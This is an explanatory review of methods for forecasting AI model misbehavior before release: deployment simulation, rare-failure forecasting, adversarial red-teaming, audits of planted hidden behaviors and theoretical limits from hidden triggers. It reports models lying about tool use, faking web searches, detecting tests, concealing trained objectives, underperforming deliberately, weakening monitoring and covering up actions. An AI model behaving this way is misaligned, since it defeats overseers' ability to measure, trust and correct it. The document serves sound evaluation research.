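Chaudhary and colleagues report, with 95% confidence, that a small Qwen3 model had at least a 24% chance of revealing private email information under one set of adversarial prompts. They also tested Qwen-VL, a model that reads images, on driving scenes. It had at least a 90% chance of giving incorrect and unsafe responses for right turns in the rain.

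These figures apply to the distributions that the programmers wrote. Two teams could describe "harmful conversations" with different networks and correctly certify very different failure rates for the same model. Either figure would predict the failure rate among a product's users only if its network resembled what those users ask.

The certificate also depends on the judge's accuracy. If the judge misses half of the harmful answers, the true failure rate is about twice the measured one. The judge and any other tools must also behave the same way throughout and carry nothing over between runs. An agent that keeps its memory between runs would violate this requirement.

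### Replaying real conversations

A developer with an existing product can take test contexts from actual use. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) tested this approach at OpenAI. They sampled conversations between users and an older model, cut each one off after a user's message, and had a new model write the next reply. They call this method deployment simulation.

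An automated audit first searches the new replies for kinds of misbehavior that nobody has been tracking. Another model then grades every reply for each known kind of misbehavior. The share of bad replies is the forecast for how often the new model will misbehave once released. After release, the researchers apply the same graders to real conversations and compare the results with the forecast.

The study used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, with identifying information automatically removed. The conversations came from four models in the GPT-5 series. Graders looked for 20 kinds of misbehavior, from hateful content to lying about the results of a tool. The main test was a forecast for GPT-5.4 based on conversations with GPT-5.2. The researchers also made retrospective forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2.

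For comparison, they used two simpler methods. One was OpenAI's existing set of "challenging prompts", real conversations selected because earlier models had responded badly to them. The other was to assume that every rate would be the same as the previous model's.

### How accurate were the forecasts?

A developer may first want to know whether a new model will misbehave more often or less often than the old one. Where the researchers could compare the two methods, the simulation correctly predicted the direction of the change in 92% of cases and the challenging prompts in 54%, counting only kinds of misbehavior whose rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5.

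These percentages represent 12 and 7 correct predictions out of 13. Three of the six errors from the challenging prompts concerned extremism. No model gave an unsafe answer to any of the extremism prompts, so those prompts couldn't reveal that the rate in real use had risen or fallen by factors of between 2.5 and 18. With small changes included, the simulation was right in 20 of 27 cases and the challenging prompts in 16.

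The forecast rates also correlated strongly with the actual ones (*r* = 0.91 on a logarithmic scale, across 60 combinations of model and kind of misbehavior). Some of this agreement is easy to achieve, because some kinds of misbehavior are hundreds of times more common than others and tend to stay that way. Comparing the forecasts with an assumption of no change is therefore a stricter test than the correlation.

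Williams and colleagues had registered the hypothesis that their simulation-based forecasts for GPT-5.4 would be more accurate than the previous model's rates, but the data did not support it (*p* = 0.66). The forecasts were better for 11 of the 20 kinds of misbehavior but slightly worse on average. The table shows some of the largest gains and losses, as rates per 100,000 replies.

| Misbehavior | GPT-5.2, actual | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, actual |
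|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Presenting made-up facts as true | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| "Calculator hacking" | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The simulation gave early warning that GPT-5.4 would lie about its tools three times as often as its predecessor, which the no-change assumption could not do. The simulation was more accurate than that assumption in 8 of 11 cases where rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but in only 3 of 9 cases with smaller changes. Its better record on large changes is less useful because a developer doesn't know in advance which rates will change that much.

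The forecasts for GPT-5.4 were also only partly advance predictions. The researchers registered one set before the model's release, then improved the simulation and registered a second set after release but before looking at the outcomes. The first set did not significantly beat either simpler method. In the final analysis, the simulation estimated rates better than the challenging prompts did (*p* = 0.047). However, the researchers had corrected data errors after seeing the outcomes, and they advise against treating this result as confirming their hypothesis.

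### Why did the largest errors occur?

Calculator hacking means using a web browser as a calculator while pretending to search the web. GPT-5.4 did it 21 times as often as the simulation had predicted. Williams and colleagues write that errors of this size limit how much anyone can rely on the method in its current form.

The researchers separated two possible causes by having GPT-5.4 also replay its own real conversations. The model and the conversations are the same in this test, so any difference between the replayed rate and the real one must come from the simulated environment. They then compared replays of GPT-5.4's conversations with replays of GPT-5.2's, which shows the effect of changes in what users were asking.

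Flaws in the copy of the environment caused most of the largest errors. With a perfect copy, the worst forecast would have been wrong by a factor of about 2.5. The researchers suspect the main problem was that they generated replies with different software from what serves ChatGPT, and they have since fixed this. In OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), a replay of GPT-5.5's own conversations matched the real rates with a median error of a factor of 1.2.

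According to the same document, OpenAI now compares simulations of the new and old models, so that errors common to both tend to cancel out. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest model in that family, OpenAI forecast that disallowed sexual content would rise from 0.05% to 0.07% of replies and that bad responses about mental health would fall from 0.03% to 0.02%. But it could not fairly check the forecasts it had published for GPT-5.5, because it had changed the simulation too much in the meantime, so those forecasts did not make it accountable.

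Williams and colleagues also found that the median week-to-week variation in rates of misbehavior within one model's deployment was greater than the median change from one model to the next. For the kinds of misbehavior that varied most, however, the change between models was larger. Changes to the system prompt and other adjustments that OpenAI made after release may explain some of the weekly variation. Because a system prompt is part of the context, this is evidence from ordinary use that context can affect safety about as much as a new version does. The weekly variation is also a reason to replay recent conversations instead of old ones.

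### Can a model tell that it is being tested?

A model that recognizes a test may behave better than it does in real use, and the measured failure rate would then be wrong however many contexts were tested. Williams and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 records of its own work and asked it whether each came from an evaluation or from real use. It labeled 5.4% of the real conversations as evaluations, compared with between 98.9% and 100% for each group of standard tests. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that it labeled 5.1% of simulated conversations as evaluations.

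The model's reasoning suggested that it relied on obvious features of the format, such as exam-style questions or a request to produce a file called "solution.py". The real conversations it mistook for tests mostly came from people trying out the model's abilities or asking for help with schoolwork.

The researchers also examined GPT-5.2's written reasoning. In alignment tests, it explicitly considered that it might be in an evaluation in 1.2–26.8% of cases, compared with 0.018% in real use. It reasoned about how someone might be overseeing or grading it in 62–76% of alignment tests, compared with 0.12% of real conversations. In the simulation, all such rates were within a factor of 2.6 of those in real use.

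These results strongly support using real conversations, but they come from GPT-5.2 continuing conversations that it had originally held itself. When a developer tests a new model, an older model wrote the earlier replies in each conversation, and the new model might detect the difference in style. The study did not measure whether this happens.

### Agents and outside auditors

Replaying a conversation is harder when the model uses tools. A coding agent may make hundreds of tool calls that read or change files, and the files have usually changed since the original session. Letting an unreleased model act on live systems could cause the harm the test is supposed to predict.

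Williams and colleagues therefore had another model simulate the tools. They tested this on about 120,000 sessions in which OpenAI employees had used Codex, the company's coding agent. To make the simulation realistic, they gave the simulating model the original session, a copy of the code from that time, a database of past tool results, and read-only access to network services. A third model then compared a real and a simulated continuation and had to pick the real one. It chose the simulated one 11.6% of the time when the simulating model lacked the extra material and 49.5% of the time, close to guessing, when the simulating model had all of it.

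The original session is less helpful when the new model approaches the task very differently. The simulation may therefore be least accurate for the new behavior that a developer most wants to see.

OpenAI has used simulations of internal coding work to compare later models. According to Futurum Group's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra*, GPT-6 Astra produced about half as many high-severity warnings as GPT-5.6 Sol in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal tasks. Six days after publishing the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI added a clarification that the absence of observed failures in its alignment tests "does not establish reliability across settings".

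Outside auditors have no access to ChatGPT's private conversations, so Williams and colleagues also tested a public substitute, WildChat. It contains conversations from 2023 and 2024 with users who got free access to older OpenAI models in exchange for letting researchers publish what they wrote. Williams and colleagues replayed 100,000 of these conversations with each of three newer models.

The resulting estimates differed from the actual rates by an average factor of 2.44 (compared with 1.75 for estimates from recent private conversations). They were right about which of two models would misbehave less in 63.9% of comparisons, versus 50% by guessing. Auditors usually can't read a model's private reasoning either. Withholding the reasoning from the grader raised the average error for misaligned behavior from a factor of 2.5 to 3.1, though the difference was not statistically significant.

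The WildChat conversations were up to three years old and came from users of much weaker models, but they still gave roughly the right rates. This is useful evidence that results can transfer between contexts. However, both collections consist of people chatting with an OpenAI model, so the result may not extend to coding agents or to other companies' products.

### What the replays leave out

The ChatGPT forecasts covered only users who allow OpenAI to use their conversations to improve its models. They excluded temporary chats, business accounts, Codex, conversations with attached files, and all API use. So a company that builds a product on the API, with its own system prompt and documents, can't take these rates as estimates for its own users.

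Each replay also stops after one reply. In real use, the reply would affect what the user writes next, so a small difference in the first answer could lead to a very different conversation. In preliminary experiments, Williams and colleagues found that simulating several turns did not meaningfully improve their forecasts. This result is reassuring about average rates in ordinary chat but weak evidence about misbehavior that builds up over a long session.

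A sample can also miss rare failures. OpenAI says that its experiments could not be expected to measure behavior that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages. To find new kinds of misbehavior, it needs several examples of each. The researchers predicted that no new kind of misalignment would appear in about 0.003% or more of GPT-5.4's real replies. They based this threshold on their sample of about 700,000 conversations, in which something that happens at that rate should appear about 20 times. The chance of seeing it fewer than ten times is 0.5%. They allowed for up to ten new kinds, which brings the total chance of error to 5%.

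The audit found no new kinds of misbehavior in GPT-5.4's conversations, as predicted. However, the calculation assumes that the audit detects every new kind of misbehavior that occurs at least ten times. The main evidence for this is a retrospective check, which showed that the audit would have detected calculator hacking before the release of GPT-5.1, the first model to do it. But calculator hacking was fairly common.

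### Forecasting failures that the test did not contain

A test that records only whether each response was harmful can miss large differences in risk between prompts. One prompt might produce a harmful response once in ten tries and another once in a million, yet both will usually pass a single trial. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) instead estimates each prompt's elicitation probability, which is the chance that it produces a harmful response. It then uses the riskiest prompts in a small test to predict how risky the worst prompt will be in a much larger deployment.

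Let *p* be a prompt's elicitation probability. Jones and colleagues convert it into a score,

ψ = −log(−log p),

which increases with *p*. Let S(ψ) be the share of prompts that score above ψ. A branch of statistics called extreme value theory shows that the highest values in large samples tend to follow one of three patterns. The researchers assume the Gumbel pattern, in which the logarithm of this share falls along a straight line at high scores:

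log S(ψ) = aψ + b,

where *a* is negative. They fit the line to the ten highest scores in the test. To find the score that only one prompt in *n* exceeds, they set S(ψ) to 1/n and solve:

Q(n) = −(log n + b)/a.

Converting this score back gives the forecast probability, exp(−exp(−Q(n))).

For example, suppose one prompt in 100 has an elicitation probability above 0.0045%, and one in 1,000 has a probability above 0.67%. The value of −log *p* has halved, from 10 to 5. If the straight line continues, it halves again with each further tenfold increase in the number of prompts, which gives a forecast of about 8% for the worst prompt in 10,000 and 29% for the worst in 100,000. An evaluator could run all 1,000 prompts once without seeing a failure and still have grounds to expect that a larger deployment will include a prompt that produces the failure almost a third of the time.

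Many small probabilities can also add up. If each of 100,000 prompts has a one in 100,000 chance of producing a harmful response, the chance of at least one such response is about 63%.

Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for information about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, with up to 100,000 automatically written prompts for each. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the worst of 90,000, the forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 86% of the time. Across all the test sizes they tried, 72% of forecasts were that close. The average error was a factor of about 50, so some forecasts must have been off by far more than a factor of ten. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fits a curve to all the prompts instead of only the riskiest.

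Most of these tests measured the chance that the model would write one particular sentence, which takes little compute, but a real harmful answer could take many forms. In a smaller experiment, the researchers sampled full answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku and checked them for a key term. In 75% of cases, the method correctly predicted whether the worst prompt would succeed more than half the time.

In another experiment, closer to the problem of varying deployments, the researchers had a model write 100,000 system prompts for assistants in fields such as sales and medicine, with various personalities. They then gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet multiple-choice questions in which one option was misaligned, such as avoiding a shutdown. They forecast the highest probability of the model choosing that option under any of the system prompts, with an average error of 5 percentage points. The average error was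 14 points where no system prompt in the test had pushed this probability above 50%. A developer could use such forecasts to estimate how badly a model might behave under the worst of many thousands of customers' system prompts, though answers to multiple-choice questions may not match what a model does in practice.

All these forecasts assume that test prompts and later prompts come from the same distribution. Jones and colleagues varied only the number of prompts and left shifts in the kind of prompt for later work. They hope that past use will be representative for many risks, but note that attackers adapt to a model and that users take up new tasks as models improve. The straight line predicts what larger samples of the same kind of prompt will contain, but a new kind of prompt could follow a different line or no straight line at all.

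### Collecting examples of rare behavior

A forecast that a failure will occur doesn't show what the failure will look like, and developers need examples to find its cause. Ordinary sampling produces about one example of a 1-in-100,000 behavior per 100,000 responses. Xun, Johnson and colleagues (2026) tested in *PosteriorBench* whether realistic examples can be obtained with less compute.

The aim is to sample the responses showing the behavior that a model would naturally give. If p(y) is the probability of response *y* and p(S) is the total probability of all responses that show the behavior, each of those responses should appear with probability p(y)/p(S). Telling a model to misbehave may produce many examples, but they may differ from those that occur in use.

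To have a reliable standard for comparison, Xun and colleagues used a small Qwen model to generate a billion short responses, 50 million to each of 20 prompts. They built 21 tasks from behaviors that a text search can detect, such as swearing or unprompted mentions of goblins. The frequency of these behaviors ranges from about one response in 100,000 to one in ten. They scored each method on its cost, how much of the true variety its examples covered, and how realistic the examples were.

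No method was faithful while also using little compute. Methods that add a system prompt or edit the model's activations use little compute, but they stopped improving after about 100,000 runs of the model. Training a copy of the model on genuine examples gave better results after about a million runs, but it requires first finding those examples by ordinary sampling, which takes the compute that the researchers wanted to save.

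One task involved swearing in response to a question about what "get sandbagged" means. Genuine examples were ordinary definitions that contained a swear word, but editing the activations produced broken words mixed with profanity. A developer who studied that output would learn little about why the model sometimes swears at a user.

In limited tests, the low-compute methods were also far from faithful on two larger models with about 30 billion parameters each. All the methods did worse on longer responses with more complex behaviors, such as encouraging suicide. Because each task uses a fixed prompt, the benchmark mainly measures how well a method finds rare responses in a known context. Finding the rare contexts is a further problem, which Xun and colleagues suggest the same approach could address by using a model to simulate users and write the prompts.

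### Does any of this reach new contexts?

If future use contains the same contexts as the sample in different proportions, a sampled bound weakens predictably. For example, if no context becomes more than three times as common as in the sampled distribution, the average failure rate can at most triple, so a bound of 0.3% becomes 0.9%.

The sample places no limit on the rate of harmful responses in contexts that the sampled distribution lacks altogether. If 5% of next year's use is in entirely new contexts, every response in that 5% could, as far as the sample shows, be harmful. The guaranteed bound on the overall rate of harmful responses then rises from 0.3% to about 5.3%, almost all of it from the untested contexts.

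The increase may be much smaller than this worst case. From one GPT-5 model to the next, changes in what users asked caused only modest errors in the forecasts, and WildChat gave roughly correct rates despite its age. Old conversations can also bring out new behavior. Replaying GPT-5 conversations with GPT-5.1 would have revealed calculator hacking, although the original replies did not contain it.

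In all these cases, people used a chatbot in broadly similar ways. Williams and colleagues say their results are not evidence that the method would cope with a sudden change in what a model can do. New tools, connections to other services and changes in how people use the product can create contexts unlike any in past conversations.

For example, conversations from before a product had memory contain no saved notes, so replaying them could not reveal that these notes can lead an agent to skip important checks, as they did in Liang and colleagues' experiments.

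Developers can write new contexts themselves, as Jones and colleagues did with their system prompts and as Lumos allows. This can show that a failure is possible in a context that no user has yet created. But evaluators don't know how common an invented context will be, so they have to guess its weight in the average. Williams and colleagues suggest sampling more risky conversations and then correcting for the imbalance, but the correction requires knowing how common each type of conversation is in real use.

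Developers can also keep measuring after release. Jones and colleagues propose tracking the highest elicitation probability among the prompts users send. If a new kind of prompt has a 2% chance of producing a dangerous answer, the first reply will probably be harmless, but sampling many replies to that prompt can reveal the risk. The developer may then be able to act before a harmful answer reaches anyone. This works only for behaviors the developer already knows to measure, and only once the new contexts have started to arrive.

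## What does searching for the worst context add?

In an adversarial search, people or programs deliberately look for dangerous contexts before they turn up in use, changing their prompts according to how the model responds. In the tutoring example, a random test of 1,000 answers would probably miss the one school whose course material causes trouble, but a tester who thought of trying unusual course material might find the problem in an afternoon.

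A search that finds a harmful response shows that the model can fail, however many tests it passed before. An unsuccessful search doesn't rule out failures, because a searcher with more time or different tools might find one. A random sample gives an estimate of how often failures happen, even when it contains none, but it is weak evidence about the worst context.

| Claim | What random sampling can do | What a search can do |
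|---|---|---|
| Safe in one stated context | Support it, with enough responses in that context | Refute it, by proving that harm is too likely |
| Safe on average | Support it, if the contexts come from the stated distribution | Very little, unless someone knows how common the contexts it finds are |
| Safe in every context in a set | Refute it, if a bad context happens to come up | Refute it with a single bad context, but not establish it by finding none |

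One harmful response shows only that r(c), the chance of harm in that context, is above zero, and a chance above zero may still be acceptable. The tester can estimate r(c) by sampling new responses in the same context. The estimate must exclude the earlier responses, because a context that stood out among thousands for its bad results probably looks worse than it is.

### How much more does a search find?

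*CART* (Zhang, Lv and colleagues, 2026) compares an adaptive search with a fixed set of tests. One model (the challenger) writes tests, the target model responds, and a third model judges the result. The program first covers 12 kinds of risk, then devotes more of its budget to the kinds that have produced failures. The challenger can draw on a collection of 4,090 existing test cases. For comparison, the researchers sent unchanged cases from the same collection to the target.

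The search found more failures than the unchanged cases did in every target model tested both ways. The gap was largest for agents with tools, where the unchanged cases produced almost no failures. In the published examples, a model handled the original request safely but failed once the challenger put the request in a different setting.

The results also depended heavily on the challenger and the judge. In one experiment, the target was a Kimi model throughout, and seven models each took a turn as challenger and as judge. The unchanged cases produced failure rates of 0–5.5%, depending on the judge. The rates were 8–22% with Gemini as the challenger and 28–77% with GPT. The judge's scores also steer the later tests, so these ranges reflect more than differences in the judges' strictness. Zhang and colleagues stress that the rates describe what a search finds, not how often failures happen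 in use.

Following up on weaknesses can mean neglecting other areas. On tests of whether models used tools only as authorized, four of the seven target models failed some of the unchanged cases but had no failures in the search. The two sets of tests were different, and the search may have used little of its budget on tool use.

Expert attackers often succeed when they have a whole conversation to work with. *Certified Multi-Turn Robustness for LLM Safety via Compositional Bounds and Safety Persistence* (Liu, Chong and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2024 study in which human red-teamers got past deployed defenses more than 70% of the time.

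Some searches look for prompts that an ordinary user might write. Transluce, a nonprofit lab, trains models to write realistic prompts that bring out a specified behavior. In one example from the talk *Scalable Oversight and Understanding*, a Qwen model encouraged self-harm in response to a simulated user with depression. This behavior is very rare, but a developer would want to know about it before release.

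### When a search finds nothing

Usually nobody can tell whether an unsuccessful search has missed something. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) could tell, because they had planted the problems to be found. They trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each to have one of 14 hidden behaviors, such as a subtle preference for Russia's geopolitical interests, and not to admit to it. An agent built on Claude Haiku 4.5 then investigated each version 16 times without being told what to look for. A run succeeded if any of the agent's ten guesses was right.

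With ordinary chat alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The best additional tool raised this to 58.0%, so in 42% of runs the audit still missed a behavior that was certainly there. On the hardest group of models, the agent's average success rate across all tools was 22.2%.

One planted behavior was to give Anthropic researchers only positive feedback while treating everyone else normally. The agent rarely discovered this through ordinary chat. Another tool had the model write users' messages, and many of the users it invented said they worked at Anthropic. With that clue, the agent found the behavior in 15 of 16 runs on one version and 14 of 16 on another.

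Planted behaviors may be easier to find than ones that emerge gradually in ordinary training. But Haiku 4.5 is a small model, and a stronger investigator might miss less. Human teams have had mixed results too. Sheshadri and colleagues cite one experiment in which three of four teams found a model's hidden objective, and another in which access to models' inputs and outputs was not enough to identify the ones that deliberately underperformed.

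Even an auditor that knows what to look for can get very different results depending on its context. In *Audit tools of the trade*, Slater, Lundqvist and colleagues (2026) used Petri, a program in which an auditor model invents a scenario and plays everyone and everything the target model interacts with. The auditors tried to get coding agents to cheat on impossible tasks, and three other models scored the cheating from 1 to 10.

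In the two pairings with Grok 4.5 as the auditor, giving it a real codebase for inspiration lowered the average score from 4.8 to 1.3 and from 3.9 to 1.8. The target models had not changed, so the lower scores would have been falsely reassuring. Giving the auditors records of how the target had behaved on a related benchmark raised the scores in all four pairings, in one case from 1.7 to 6.1. Showing the auditors only the benchmark's abstract produced most of this increase. However, the records had no such effect when the researchers described the cheating differently, and neither the codebase nor the records had a consistent effect on the two other behaviors they studied.

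Auditor models may also refuse the task. GPT-5.6 Sol's safeguards blocked Slater and colleagues' audits of compliance with harmful requests unless the auditor had the codebase. *ANCHOR* (2026) describes how auditors that have to play malicious users refuse or fail to get harmful results, which makes the target look safer than it is.

### What ordinary use reveals

People who design a search have to decide where to look. In the *AuditBench* experiments, one tool gave the agent the results of standard Petri audits, which mostly concern high-stakes sabotage. With this tool, the agent succeeded slightly less often than with chat alone (30.9% against 35.5%), partly because it followed up those leads instead of exploring on its own.

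Real conversations can reveal problems that nobody thought to look for, such as the calculator hacking described earlier. In OpenAI's forecasts, real conversations also predicted changes in misbehavior better than prompts chosen because earlier models had failed on them. Williams and colleagues still consider stress tests crucial for rare, severe failures, however. In a separate OpenAI project, AI models reviewed real conversations and found some problems that the users did not seem to have noticed.

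Sampling can also show that a failure is more common in one group of users than in another. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* looked for agents that seriously weakened monitoring or review without permission. This happened in 1.9% of sessions in the SWE-chat collection and 0.0% of sessions from Transluce's staff.

Some failures are so rare that only very large-scale monitoring is likely to catch them. The *Claude Mythos Preview System Card* reports that automated monitoring found clear cases of early versions of the model covering up their actions in fewer than one in a million coding sessions. A sample of 700,000 conversations, like the one OpenAI used for its GPT-5.4 forecasts, could easily contain no example of a failure that rare.

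### How wrong can a test be?

Vishal Srivastava's *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation* calculates how inaccurate a test can be when a failure is rare in testing but common in use. In one example, engineers test a self-driving car mostly in good weather, but the buyer lives somewhere snowy.

The failure happens only on certain inputs, called triggers, which make up at most a share ε of the inputs in testing and at least a share δ in use. (This ε is not the acceptable level of risk.) *L* is the difference in average harm between triggers and other inputs, on a scale from 0 to 1.

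Suppose an evaluator has to distinguish a safe model from an unsafe one that behaves identically except on triggers. The chance that *m* random test inputs contain no trigger is at least (1 − ε)ᵐ. In that case, the test results are the same for both models, so the evaluator has to give both the same estimate of risk. But their true risks in use differ by at least δL, so the estimate is off by at least δL/2 for one of them. The published proof uses a looser argument, which halves this figure. Whatever method the evaluator uses, the expected error for at least one of the models is at least

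(δL/4)(1 − ε)ᵐ.

With ε = 0.00001, δ = 0.1, *L* = 1 and 10,000 samples, the test has a 90% chance of containing no trigger, and the expected error is at least 0.023. If the model does harm only on triggers, it does harm in a tenth of its use. Yet after a test with no failures, the evaluator could report with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 0.03%. That is true of the test distribution, where the rate is 0.001%, but far too low for deployment.

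The evaluator needs ln(20)/ε samples, or about 300,000, to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one trigger. In the theorem, one trigger is enough to tell the two models apart. But a real evaluator who saw one failure in 300,000 tests would still not know that a tenth of real inputs would cause it.

### Searching for hidden triggers

An evaluator who suspects that snow is a problem can go and test in snow. To cover evaluators who choose each input in light of earlier results, Srivastava scatters the triggers at random, so that earlier results give no clue to where they are. The expected error in the worst case is then at least

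(εL/4)(1 − mε).

With the same numbers, the bound is only about two in a million. It is weak because randomly scattered triggers are, on average, as rare in use as in testing. It therefore doesn't show that a search can miss a failure that is common in use.

A stronger result relies on cryptography. A trapdoor one-way function is easy to compute but practically impossible to reverse without a secret key. In Srivastava's construction, each input has two parts, and the input is a trigger if applying the function to the second part gives the first. Someone with the key can make every input in use a trigger, while an evaluator without the key has almost no chance of finding one in any realistic amount of time.

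This result assumes that such functions exist, which nobody has proved. It also assumes that the evaluator can't compute the function even in the easy direction. Otherwise, the evaluator could choose any second part and calculate the matching first part.

Access to the model's internals might help, but Srivastava's theorem is weak evidence that it does. The theorem applies to an evaluator with a probe, a program that detects from the model's activations whether an input is a trigger. If the probe is right about 95% of triggers and 95% of other inputs, the theorem requires about 49,000 samples from use, and as many from testing, to estimate the risk to within five percentage points with 95% confidence. This number doesn't depend on how rare triggers are in testing. But an evaluator who has samples from use, and can recognize harm, could get the same precision by counting the harmful responses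 in about 740 of them.

In Sheshadri and colleagues' experiments, tools that used the model's activations raised the agent's average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on the easiest group of models. But they lowered it by three to four percentage points on models trained more strongly not to confess.

### Do trained models hide failures this well?

Srivastava points out that these are worst-case models and that the bounds don't imply typical trained models behave this way. An ordinary model is unlikely to fail only on a scattered set of inputs with no pattern. Its failures usually have something in common, so finding one can lead a searcher to others. This is partly why the searches in *CART* worked.

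The first bound is the most relevant to ordinary models because it requires only that triggers are rarer in testing than in use. Saved notes are a plausible example of such a trigger if evaluators test an agent only with an empty memory, but this trigger is not hard to find once somebody thinks to test with notes.

A saboteur who controls a model's training could plant a trigger chosen to be hard to guess. The cryptographic result is a reason not to rely on testing alone to detect such sabotage, although nobody has shown that ordinary training produces anything similar.

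### Can a proof replace the search?

Recent work offers proofs, but of much narrower claims than safety in every context.

*Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues, 2026) studies one fixed prompt. The possible responses form a tree that branches at every token, and the model assigns each branch an exact probability. The researchers use the model's activations to decide which branches to explore first. Whenever a branch becomes harmful, they add its probability to a running total. The branches don't overlap, so the total can't exceed the true probability of harm.

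Researchers asked a small Llama model for the ingredients of an explosive. About 1,000 tokens of ordinary samples contained nothing harmful, which gave a 95% interval of zero to 5.2% for the probability of harm. With the same number of tokens, the guided search proved that this probability was at least four in ten million. Only sampling gave an upper limit, so the true probability could still be as high as about 5%.

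For another model and a similar question, the proven minimum was about two in 100 trillion, which a developer could safely ignore. The proofs also depend on the definition of harm, which here was a response containing at least one of three chemical names.

Other researchers combine search with sampling to estimate the rate of harmful behavior itself. In *Predicting rare LLM failures with 30× fewer rollouts*, Pernice and Aranguri blended a small Qwen model with a less safe version of it to estimate how often the original showed rare harmful behaviors. They used a thirtieth of the samples that ordinary sampling would need.

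Guarantees for whole conversations are harder. Let *p* be the lowest probability that a conversation stays safe for one more turn, whatever safe state it is in and whatever the attacker does within set limits. The simplest guarantee for *k* turns multiplies these probabilities:

pᵏ.

If *p* is 0.95, the guarantee is 0.60 for 10 turns, 0.36 for 20 and 0.08 for 50. Actual conversations may be much safer, because *p* describes the worst moment and most turns may be far less risky. But if each turn had an independent 95% chance of staying safe, these figures would be exact. A better guarantee therefore requires some knowledge of how conversations develop.

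Liu, Chong and colleagues sort conversations into a few groups and calculate separate probabilities for staying within a group and moving to another. Suppose a 20-turn conversation moves between groups three times, with a 98% chance of staying safe on each turn within a group and a 70% chance on each move. The guarantee is 0.98¹⁷ × 0.7³, or about 0.24. If the worst turn overall had a 90% chance, the simple method would give 0.12.

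They applied the method to six older models. The table compares some of the guarantees with how often conversations stayed safe under a gradually escalating attack.

| Model | Turns | Guaranteed | Observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 5 | 55% | 78% |
| GPT-4o | 10 | 32% | 62% |
| Llama 2 7B chat | 5 | 36% | 55% |
| Llama 2 7B chat | 20 | 2% | 22% |

The guarantee has two limits. It covers only attackers who change at most five characters in each reference message, which excludes the escalating attack in the table. The researchers also estimated the worst-case probabilities from 100 samples per group, and a sample that small can easily miss the worst case.

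Long tasks need extremely reliable steps. For a 90% guarantee over 20 turns, the simple method requires *p* to be about 99.5%. For the same guarantee, an agent that takes 1,000 steps would need about 99.99% at each one. Showing this by sampling in just one context would take nearly 30,000 responses without a failure, and *p* has to hold in every context the agent might reach.

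## How would one evaluate a system that keeps adapting?

An agent with memory partly creates its own future contexts, because it later reads the notes it writes. A test at release covers only the first of those contexts. Pacchiardi and colleagues propose that evaluators study trajectories, meaning how a system's behavior changes as it gains experience. Retesting each copy of a system after every change would be ideal, but it isn't feasible when every user's copy changes after every session.

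### Profiles and trajectories

A system's full state, *z*, includes every note and every weight, which is too much to compare directly. Pacchiardi and colleagues summarize it in a behavioral profile of capabilities and propensities. Capabilities are what the system can do, such as planning many steps ahead. Propensities are what it tends to do under given conditions, such as refusing to write malware. Psychologists similarly describe people by their traits instead of their genes and life histories. The profile leaves out individual stored facts, such as a customer's password, and the system's tools and permissions, although these also affect what it does.

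A short list of traits is useful only if behavior in one test predicts behavior in others. Liang and colleagues found that saved notes barely affected Fable 5 in one test but strongly affected it in another, so evaluators may need to measure many narrow propensities instead.

The proposal aims to map the profiles a system can reach, estimate how likely it is to reach them, and forecast where a particular copy is heading. Mapping matters most for ordinary use, because developers can use it to estimate how often innocent experience leads to bad behavior. Forecasting is most useful against attackers, since it might reveal that someone is steering a copy toward a dangerous profile.

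### Inside the sandbox

To map the profiles, evaluators run copies of the system in a sandbox, a controlled environment that simulates long use:

1. Generate experience. Evaluators can write the inputs themselves, have other models play users who react to the system, or let the system choose its next step.
2. Let the system adapt. It gets feedback from fixed rules, simulated people or its own reflection, and updates its memory or weights as it would in use.
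3. Pause its ability to learn.
4. Measure its capabilities and propensities with benchmarks and red-teaming.
5. Turn learning back on and return to the first step.

Without the pause, the tests would become part of the system's experience. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative essay warns that a system under constant evaluation might learn to pass evaluations instead of learning to be safe.

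Adaptation can also take time. *Continual-ARC* (2026) ran agents through long series of tasks and waited 40 seconds after each one, because OpenClaw starts reviewing a session only after 30 seconds of inactivity. It also ran a nightly memory process called "dreaming" every hour instead. An evaluation that moved straight from one task to the next would have tested an agent that never finished adapting.

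### A coding agent and fifty projects

Suppose a developer wants to know whether a coding agent with frozen weights and a memory becomes more willing to run risky commands without asking. Evaluators first test 20 copies with empty memories. Each copy then works through 50 simulated projects in a different random order. Some simulated users praise speed, and others complain about requests for confirmation.

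After every ten projects, the evaluators save each copy's memory and make it read-only. They then give the agent 100 requests in which it should ask before acting, along with programming tasks that measure its skill. They can reuse the requests each time because the agent never stores them. After testing, they discard the test sessions and continue from the saved memory.

They might also check whether the agent's code is secure. *Security Impact of Coding Agent's Memory Files* (2026) compares agents on the same 36 tasks with and without a project memory file. The paper counts code as secure if the code compiles and an input known to cause a crash no longer triggers the error.

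The invented figures below show how often three of the copies ran a risky command without asking.

| Copy | Start | 10 projects | 20 | 30 | 40 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2% | 2% | 3% | 2% | 3% | 2% |
| B | 2% | 6% | 11% | 17% | 24% | 31% |
| C | 2% | 3% | 2% | 2% | 38% | 40% |

A test at release would have given 2% for all three. To confirm that memory caused the later differences, evaluators can give the same requests to a copy with its memory cleared. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* (2026) writes this comparison as

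ΔP = P(with memory) − P(after reset),

with the model, the task and the computing budget held the same. For copy C after 50 projects, the difference would be about 38 percentage points.

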